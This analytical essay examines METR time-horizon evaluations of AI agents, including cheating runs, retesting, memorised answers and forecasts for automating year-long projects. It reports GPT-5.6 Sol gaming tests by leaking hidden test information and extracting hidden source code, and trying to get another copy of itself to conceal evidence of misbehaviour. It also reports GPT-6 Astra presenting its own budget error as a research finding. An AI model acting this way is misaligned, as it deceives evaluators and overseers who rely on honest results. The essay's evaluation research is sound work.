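METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

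The time horizon then depended mainly on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The last estimate is at least 24 times the first, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

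METR endorsed none of the three ways of scoring the runs in which the agent cheated. Its usual rule is to count them as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, but an agent that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do and gives 270 hours, far beyond the range that the suite can measure. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, and the upper end of the resulting interval is nearly six years of full-time work.

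A few cheating runs can change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose an agent attempts twelve 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on six. Its success rate is 25% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 75% if they count as successes. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, the corresponding horizons are about 4.5, 16 and 57 hours.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That seems reasonable, but a forecaster can't use the judgment as new evidence for the trend, because METR relied partly on the trend to make it.

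It's better to close the loophole and rerun the task. METR did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, after agents tried to cheat on early versions of its setup. It moved the timer and the scoring code into files that agents couldn't edit. The new setup also checks that the model is untrained when the clock starts and calculates the model's error from its raw outputs instead of accepting a figure from the agent's code.

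Checking for cheating takes a lot of labour. For its time-horizon evaluations, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because of technical faults. The automatic part is cheap. In the invented 40-hour job from earlier, the agent's full record is about 3 million tokens, so Claude Fable 5.2 could read it once for about $24, compared with $107 for the run itself.

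A model with a low rate of detected cheating may still be cheating without being caught. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR writes that it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Gains that disappear on a second test

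An honest agent can still report progress that isn't real. The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported on NanoGPT disappeared on retesting, even though METR had told agents to explore ideas with a few training runs each and confirm the promising ones with eight runs.

Eight runs can be enough to measure one change, but not to choose the best of several hundred. The solution is to measure the chosen changes again and ignore the results that led to their selection. If an average of eight runs has a standard error of 0.2%, the average of METR's 40 new runs would have a standard error of about 0.09%. Picking the best of the retested changes would still favor lucky results. The best of 60 changes with no real effect would look about 0.2% faster, which is tolerable when the measured gains are 1% to 1.5%.

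METR retested every solution reported as progress, plus the best three for every $500 an agent spent, which comes to at least 60 solutions for an agent that spends $10,000. Each training run takes about 85 seconds on eight GPUs, so retesting a solution with 40 runs uses 7.6 GPU-hours, or $19 at $2.50 an hour. Retesting 60 solutions therefore adds about $1,100, or 11%, to the bill, and somewhat more when the time needed to start each training run is included.

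The price is this low only because the training runs are short. If each took a day on the same eight GPUs, testing one solution 40 times would cost $19,200, nearly twice the agent's budget. METR notes that some improvements to the training of the largest models may not be observable until a company has spent millions of dollars on computation. An evaluator can't afford to repeat such a run 40 times, so a claimed match on that kind of work will be much less certain.

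### Answers the agent already knew

METR originally started some of its NanoGPT runs from record 12, a program from November 2024 that took about five minutes to train the model. Some of the agents already knew techniques from later records. When METR asked about recent records, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 named the techniques behind records 13, 14 and 18. During its run, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with the change from record 14. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but some of its changes closely resembled records 18, 22 and 24.

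An agent can appear to match a large amount of human work by recalling solutions from memory. METR estimates that people spent about 1,650 hours on all 82 records, and its cost figures imply that roughly 1,300 of those hours came after record 19. An agent that remembered only those later records could appear to do almost eight months of full-time work just by typing them in. Its token count would also be little help in estimating what a new problem requires, because human contributors spent most of their time looking for ideas, and the agent would have skipped that search.

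METR did not use these runs as evidence. Its main runs began from record 78, set in March 2026, which is later than the training data of every model it tested except Opus 4.8. It also asked the models about later records, and none, including Opus 4.8, showed any knowledge of them. This is a good test but not a conclusive one, because GPT-5.5's earlier run suggests that an agent might use a remembered idea without mentioning where it came from.

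Evaluators should question the model to check for memorized answers before the expensive runs, because this costs almost nothing. Repeating a contaminated run doesn't help, because the agent will still have the same answers memorized. The evaluator has to choose a new problem or a later starting point and pay for everything again. METR's six runs from record 78 had a combined spending limit of $60,000.

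### Would anyone use the result?

A gain can be legitimate, repeatable and original, and still be of little use. METR asked the maintainer of the NanoGPT contest to review ten changes, five from Opus 4.8 and five from GPT-5.5. The maintainer would have accepted seven of them. One of the rejected changes fixed a memory fault but didn't make training faster. The other two gave gains of about 0.5% each, but they were tuned so closely to the contest's exact target that the maintainer considered them brittle. One of them stopped updating part of the network once the model was very close to the target.

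Because the two brittle changes were fairly large, the maintainer's verdict reduced the speedup by more than it reduced the number of ideas:

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that survived retesting | 1.5% | 1% |
| Share of the gain the maintainer would accept | 60% | 50% |
| Accepted gain | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Equivalent human work, at 16 hours per 1% | 14 hours | 8 hours |

Opus 4.8 therefore matched a little under two days of human work, down from three before the review. Its expenditure horizon also falls, from the published $3,300 to at most $2,250, which is what people would need to spend to achieve the accepted gain of 0.9% at METR's rate of $2,500 per 1%. GPT-5.5's horizon falls from $2,300 to at most $1,250. If Opus 4.8 used its full $10,000, each accepted 1% cost about $11,000, up from $6,700.

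These figures are fairer because the human records in the comparison had all passed the maintainer's checks. But one maintainer's opinion is weak evidence for a precise percentage, and METR thinks fewer big improvements remain than a year ago.

Even the accepted changes may be worth less than human changes that produce the same speedup, since a percentage speedup on one small program doesn't measure how useful a change is elsewhere. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of how the program loads data, which the agent came up with after examining where its training runs lost time. But the maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", and thought it would be less useful for training other models. By contrast, human work on the same contest produced Muon, a method for updating a model's weights that is now widely used.

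METR had seen a similar gap in its earlier work on time horizons. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR reports that in a follow-up, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. METR gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

However, anyone who applies the stricter standard to agents should also adjust the human times. METR's contractors only had to satisfy the automatic scoring function. A maintainer would probably have objected to some of their solutions too, and making those acceptable would have taken longer. If a contractor needs eight hours to pass the tests and another three to tidy the code and write documentation, an agent whose work is fully acceptable has matched 11 hours of human work.

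### Work without a clear score

Some research work has no tests to pass. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which reported a time horizon of about a work week, also included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems for one of these tasks. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. On another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

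METR rated Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard of competence without being one METR would want to use.

When every attempt fails, researchers can't calculate how much compute a success would take, but they can't conclude that success is impossible either. If they rejected 30 independent designs in a row, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. At that rate, a buyer would need about ten designs to get a good one, and would have to pay an expert to read them all. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

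There is good reason to expect agents to be weaker on tasks whose results take judgment to grade. Companies train models partly by rewarding success, which is easier when a program can check the answer. OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret that gap. The employees' tasks were harder as well as less verifiable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of needing judgment to grade them.

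In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested those two models and four others in November on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its general index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) illustrates this standard with an October test of slightly older models on five categories of work that Epoch does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results with a rubric based on what it expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result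 if a person had submitted it.

That 65% score may overstate how much of the work is done, because models may have satisfied mostly the easier items, and one missed item can spoil several others. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone would have to notice the error, repeat those runs with a larger budget and rewrite the conclusions. If they trusted the written summary instead, the mistake could waste far more work than the experiment took.

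Epoch's result also slightly understates how much of its staff's work models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will always do poorly on the remaining ones, however much of the staff's work they have taken over. Comparisons of these scores over time should therefore count the retired tasks as successes.

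### The bill for an accepted result

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at the invented 40-hour job, using 120 million tokens each time, and six pass the automatic test. One of the six cheated, one fails when the evaluator repeats the test, and the client rejects another as unusable. The number of tokens per result depends on which results count:

| Results counted | Number | Tokens per result |
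|---|---|---|
| Passed the automatic test | 6 | 200 million |
| Did not cheat | 5 | 240 million |
| Passed again on a second test | 4 | 300 million |
| Accepted by the client | 3 | 400 million |

The inference compute needed to match the person has doubled, although nothing about the agent has changed. The cost in dollars rises even more, because people have to do some of the checking. The ten attempts cost $1,360 for tokens and machines, or $227 for each result that passed the automatic test. Having a model read the six passing records for signs of cheating costs another $144. A reviewer then spends four hours on each of the four results that pass the cheaper checks, for $1,600. The total is about $3,100, or $1,035 per accepted result. The agent is still much cheaper than the person, who charges $4,000, but each accepted result costs between four and five times the $227 calculated from the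 automatic test alone.

The order of the checks affects the cost. If the reviewer had read all six passing results before anyone looked for cheating or repeated the test, each accepted result would have cost about $1,300.

The client could also pay someone to repair the rejected result. That makes sense if the repair takes less than about ten hours, because beyond that a new accepted result from the agent would be cheaper. For work that agents almost never get right, the limit is much higher, because the alternative is to pay a person $4,000 to do the whole job. In either case, the repair hours count as human work, so an agent whose result needed eight hours of repair did not match 40 hours of human work on its own.

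## Using human time to forecast the automation of long projects

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents that now have a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks will reach the same rate on 2,000-hour tasks, a working year for one person, in about 20 months. This forecast extends the trend far beyond the longest tasks anyone has timed. Projects can also take a year for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of their parts.

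### From a working week to a working year

A forecaster starts from the current 50% horizon h and the doubling time D, then chooses the human time T of the target project and the success rate q it should reach. With b as the slope of METR's curve, the wait is:

months to wait = D × [ log₂(T / h) + ln(q / (1 − q)) / b ]

Here log₂(T / h) is the number of doublings needed to raise the 50% horizon to the project's length. The rest of the bracket adds doublings for reliability above 50%.

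A 50-fold increase from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings, or 20.3 months at 3.6 months each. Counting from mid-November 2026, agents would reach the target in July 2028. For 80% reliability and a slope of 0.6, the formula adds 2.3 doublings, and the date moves to April 2029. The table repeats the calculation with METR's other doubling times.

| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% | 2,000 hours at 80% |
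|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2028 | October 2028 |
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | April 2029 |
| 131 days | November 2028 | September 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2030 | July 2031 |

At 99% reliability and 3.6 months per doubling, the wait would be four years, though METR doesn't trust its curve at such high success rates.

The choice of doubling time matters most, and the doubling time may not stay constant. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) took up a sizable fraction of companies' compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. That hasn't happened yet, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, the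 20-month wait would become 26 months. If each took 10% less time, the wait would be 16 months, and the formula would give an infinite horizon after three years. The infinite horizon isn't a literal prediction, but it shows how quickly a small, steady acceleration can dominate a forecast.

The forecast also assumes a sufficient budget. Under the illustrative power law from earlier, one successful run on a 2,000-hour task would use 0.6 to 6 billion tokens. At the average token price in the invented Fable run, those tokens would cost about $550 to $5,300, while a person paid $100 an hour would earn $200,000 for the same task. The token cost of a single run is therefore unlikely to prevent automation, although the cost of failed attempts, experiments and review could.

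### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra has made two forecasts with this method that we can now compare with results. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra reasoned that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case recent growth was faster. The 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

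By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative. Cotra now guessed that the horizon on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November estimate of about a work week is at the upper edge of the January range and well below the March guess. At the current rate, the six weeks left in the year would raise it from 40 hours to only about 53.

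The March forecast had the growth rate almost exactly right. It implied a doubling every 3.5 months, from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December, and METR has since measured a doubling about every 3.6 months. The 12-hour starting point was probably too high. If the horizon was 40 hours in November and had been doubling every 3.6 months, it would have been about seven hours in February, which is close to what Barry found for Opus 4.6 with private tasks only or with a correction for noisy human times. This is only a rough check, because METR changed the task suite in between and "about a work week" is not a precise measurement. Still, it suggests that a forecaster should start from the trend line instead of the newest model's estimate, particularly when that model has nearly saturated the test.

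### Why use human time at all?

Human time predicts success on software tasks fairly well. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of human time cuts an agent's odds of success by 45%. Some measures that seem just as reasonable predict success much less well. Price, for example, also measures human effort, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that OpenAI's o1 was not significantly less likely to succeed at freelance programming jobs that paid more. A "price horizon" would therefore have been almost useless for forecasting.

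Managers already plan in hours and weeks, so they can use a time horizon more easily than an abstract ability score. Large errors in the human times also change the forecast little, provided they affect all tasks by the same factor. If every human time were 2.3 times too long, the current horizon would be 17 hours instead of 40, and the wait for a 2,000-hour horizon would grow by 1.2 doublings, or about four months. Using a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 would lengthen the wait by 19 months.

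### Different kinds of difficulty

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, objects that tasks share no common unit of difficulty for human time to measure. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. A task can be difficult because it requires doing a lot of digging, doing a lot of arithmetic, changing someone else's mind or coming up with a new scientific idea, and an agent may be good at one of these and hopeless at another.

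A commenter replied that METR's trend is an empirical regularity and doesn't need a theory of difficulty behind it. Researchers also had no first-principles reason to expect that a model's error in predicting text would track so many useful abilities, but it does. The essay's author answered that more evidence supports that relationship than supports the trend in horizons.

Researchers can test whether human time is a good measure for a kind of work by checking whether agents fail more often as tasks get longer. On video benchmarks, the failure rate hardly rises with length. METR notes that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, which extrapolates to a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. A question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video, so this figure isn't evidence that the model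 can do long tasks. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope relating success to task length is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. The essay's objection therefore rules out a single horizon for all human work, but it doesn't undermine a forecast for software, where human time passes the test.

### Skills that lag behind

The same July 2025 METR analysis estimated horizons for nine benchmarks and also found large differences between domains. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

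METR's reply is that progress looked exponential or faster in every domain it examined, so the lagging skills should get there later. Computer use was improving about as fast as software and was roughly two years behind. (The data are from March 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since.)

However, a project can't be fully automated until agents can do every essential part of it. If a year-long project needs a skill that improves at the self-driving rate, 5.6 doublings of that skill will take more than nine years, even if agents learn the rest quickly. METR likewise argues that when AI research is fully automated depends on the last skills agents acquire. It also warns that its benchmarks mostly cover things AI is relatively good at. They barely test the main skills of management or nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the US.

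### An order without distances

Human time might rank tasks roughly by difficulty without measuring how much harder one is than another. A forecaster could then be confident that agents will manage 200-hour projects before 2,000-hour ones, but not that they will manage the longer ones a year later. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* compares such a forecast to predicting the first moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

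Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time over most of METR's range. But they also found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and nobody knows the shape beyond 30 hours. If difficulty were flat between 40 and 400 hours, agents could skip 3.3 of the 5.6 doublings needed to reach 2,000 hours, and the forecast date would be up to a year earlier. A steep stretch could delay it by as much or more. This uncertainty is a more serious problem for the 2,000-hour forecast than errors in the current horizon, and only results on longer tasks can resolve it.

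### Cleaner than real jobs

METR's tasks come with precise instructions and automatic scoring. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that such tasks are usually easier than other problems because someone already knows what a solution looks like. Companies can also train models on such tasks, so benchmarks tend to measure what models are best at.

METR agrees that benchmarks are easier than real work, but doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. The forecast depends heavily on which it is. Suppose that agents' horizon on real projects is 4 hours instead of 40. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as the benchmark horizon does, the forecast date for working-year projects moves back by 12 months. If it doubles only every 6 months, agents won't reach 2,000 hours for four and a half years.

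The evidence on growth rates is thin. One commenter on the essay objects that Kwa and colleagues didn't use very messy tasks. Another points out that the trend was similar on the messier and cleaner tasks they did use.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the gap. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at its researchers' tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length unaided, even if every one eventually succeeded. That puts their unaided 50% horizon below about eight hours, while METR's estimates for the best public models went from 12 hours to at least 16. The true gap could be smaller, because some of the interventions may have been unnecessary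 and the human times are estimates.

### What makes a project long

Two projects can both take a person 2,000 hours and be very different problems for an agent. This invented software project combines five sources of length. The last column assumes 30 agents that each work four times as fast as a person:

| Source of length | One person | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separable work, in 30 parts of 40 hours | 1,200 hours | 10 hours |
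| Steps that depend on earlier steps | 400 hours | 100 hours |
| Learning on the job | 200 hours | 50 hours |
| Coordination with other people | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Waiting for experiments | 600 hours | 600 hours |
| Total | 2,600 hours | 960 hours |

The person works for 2,000 hours and waits for another 600. The agents finish in 960 hours, and experiments and other people account for five-sixths of that time. Using 300 agents would save at most another nine hours.

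More inference compute shortens separable work the most, because agents can do the parts at the same time. For dependent steps, it can allow more careful reasoning or several attempts at a difficult step, but extra agents can't start a step until the result it depends on is ready. Learning falls between these two cases. Agents can read a large codebase quickly, but some knowledge comes only from trial and error, and an agent that doesn't keep good notes may have to relearn it.

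Compute shortens the wait for experiments only indirectly, by helping agents choose better experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn's test of extra thinking was too small to confirm this effect. Agents can also remove some coordination. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now attend the office hours where teams used to help them with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding office hours. But agents still have to wait when they need a decision from a customer.

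If agents can divide up the separable work, the forecast should use the longest dependent chain instead of the total. In this project, that chain is 400 hours long, a length agents would reach in 12 months instead of 20. Cotra takes this idea further and compares many large projects to a hundred-question arithmetic test, which is made up of 100 separate 30-second tasks. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

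Cotra doubts that dividing up long projects this way will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap, and they can do far more planning and documentation than any human team would tolerate.

Dividing a project also helps only if someone can check the parts. Without checks, a project with 30 independent 40-hour parts needs a 97.7% success rate on each part to have an even chance of succeeding overall. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, that rate requires a 50% horizon of about 3,100 hours, longer than the whole project. With a reliable check after each part, agents can retry the parts that fail, so today's 40-hour horizon would be enough.

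### Bun and the need for a spending limit

The rewrite of Bun was close to the checkable case. Agents translated 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. If the team had three people, that is 6,000 hours of work. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 16-hour horizon that METR reported in May would take 31 months to reach 6,000 hours.

The forecast would have failed because Bun was a long project mostly due to the amount of code to translate. Agents could translate many files in parallel, compare each with the original and run a very large test suite on the result. The original developers had already made most of the design decisions, and Sumner was there to step in when something went wrong. A new program of the same size would involve much longer chains of decisions that each depend on earlier ones.

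Redwood Research argues that a time horizon on easily checked tasks needs a spending limit. In the retry model from earlier, with an average of two tries per eight-hour block and 24 million tokens a try, a completed block costs about $43 at the average price in the invented Fable run. The agent can then do about 190 hours of human work for $1,000, 1,900 hours for $10,000 and 19,000 hours for $100,000. Without a spending limit, its "horizon" would grow in proportion to the budget, with no improvement in the model.

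Bun's estimated bill was $165,000, so an evaluator with a $10,000 limit would have recorded a failure. For this kind of work, forecasters should extrapolate the horizon at a fixed budget or a fixed share of the human cost, and use the ordinary horizon only for work in which mistakes are hard to catch.

### Problems nobody had solved

Human time is undefined for a problem that no person has solved, such as the Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May. The conjecture stood open for decades, but that doesn't measure the time people spent working on it, and no one recorded how many hours mathematicians put in.

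Failed attempts can give a lower bound on the time people need to solve a problem. Suppose 20 mathematicians each spent 500 hours on a problem without success. If every hour of work had the same chance of producing a solution, the average time to solve it would be at least 3,300 hours, with 95% confidence. The assumption of a constant chance is weak, because people who share the same training may all miss the same idea, and another 10,000 hours from them might not help.

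The model's token use is also little help in estimating how long people would have needed, because the model evidently found a route that they had missed. Under the illustrative power law, Rybin's guess of one or two million tokens would correspond to less than an hour of human work.

Results like this show that agents can do some things that would take people a very long time. They don't show that agents have a horizon of thousands of hours, because the successes are selected and failures on similar problems rarely get attention. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* adds that famous open problems in mathematics are unusual in having a precise criterion for success. It would be more informative to choose a list of such problems in advance and record what fraction agents solve at each budget.

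### Evidence from inside AI companies

If agents were automating long research projects, AI companies should be among the first to notice, since they have the best models and plenty of research to do. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

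METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this guess means that progress without AI's help would be running at 1.2 times the old rate, and that AI multiplies that by about 1.7. But the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the guess about AI's share.

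Another plausible explanation is training models to reason at length. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread of short posts that began in 2024) points out that progress at OpenAI also sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

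These explanations lead to different forecasts. A one-time benefit from a new training method would leave Anthropic on a faster but steady trend. If AI assistance is the cause, better models should speed up work on their successors, and the doubling time should keep shrinking. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. On that view, the forecast of 20 months until models can do year-long projects is far too long. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But about a year of faster progress isn't enough to distinguish compounding growth from a one-time benefit.

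Estimates of researchers' productivity measure something else, because research also depends on compute. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic has also cited a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a gain as useful as every employee doing four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour, and calls it very unlikely.

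In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is an executive's judgment, not a measured rate of progress, so it can't be compared with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

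OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. This ratio measures how long agents ran, which can include nights, rather than how much human work they matched. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, up from $14 in late March. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's available compute had grown significantly too, so agents may not account for most of the increase. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker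 at choosing goals.

OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If METR's 40-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 870 hours by then, or five months of work. OpenAI's intervention figures suggest an upper limit of eight hours for unaided work today. If the horizon starts there instead and doubles at the same rate, it will be at most about 170 hours by March 2028, or one month of work.
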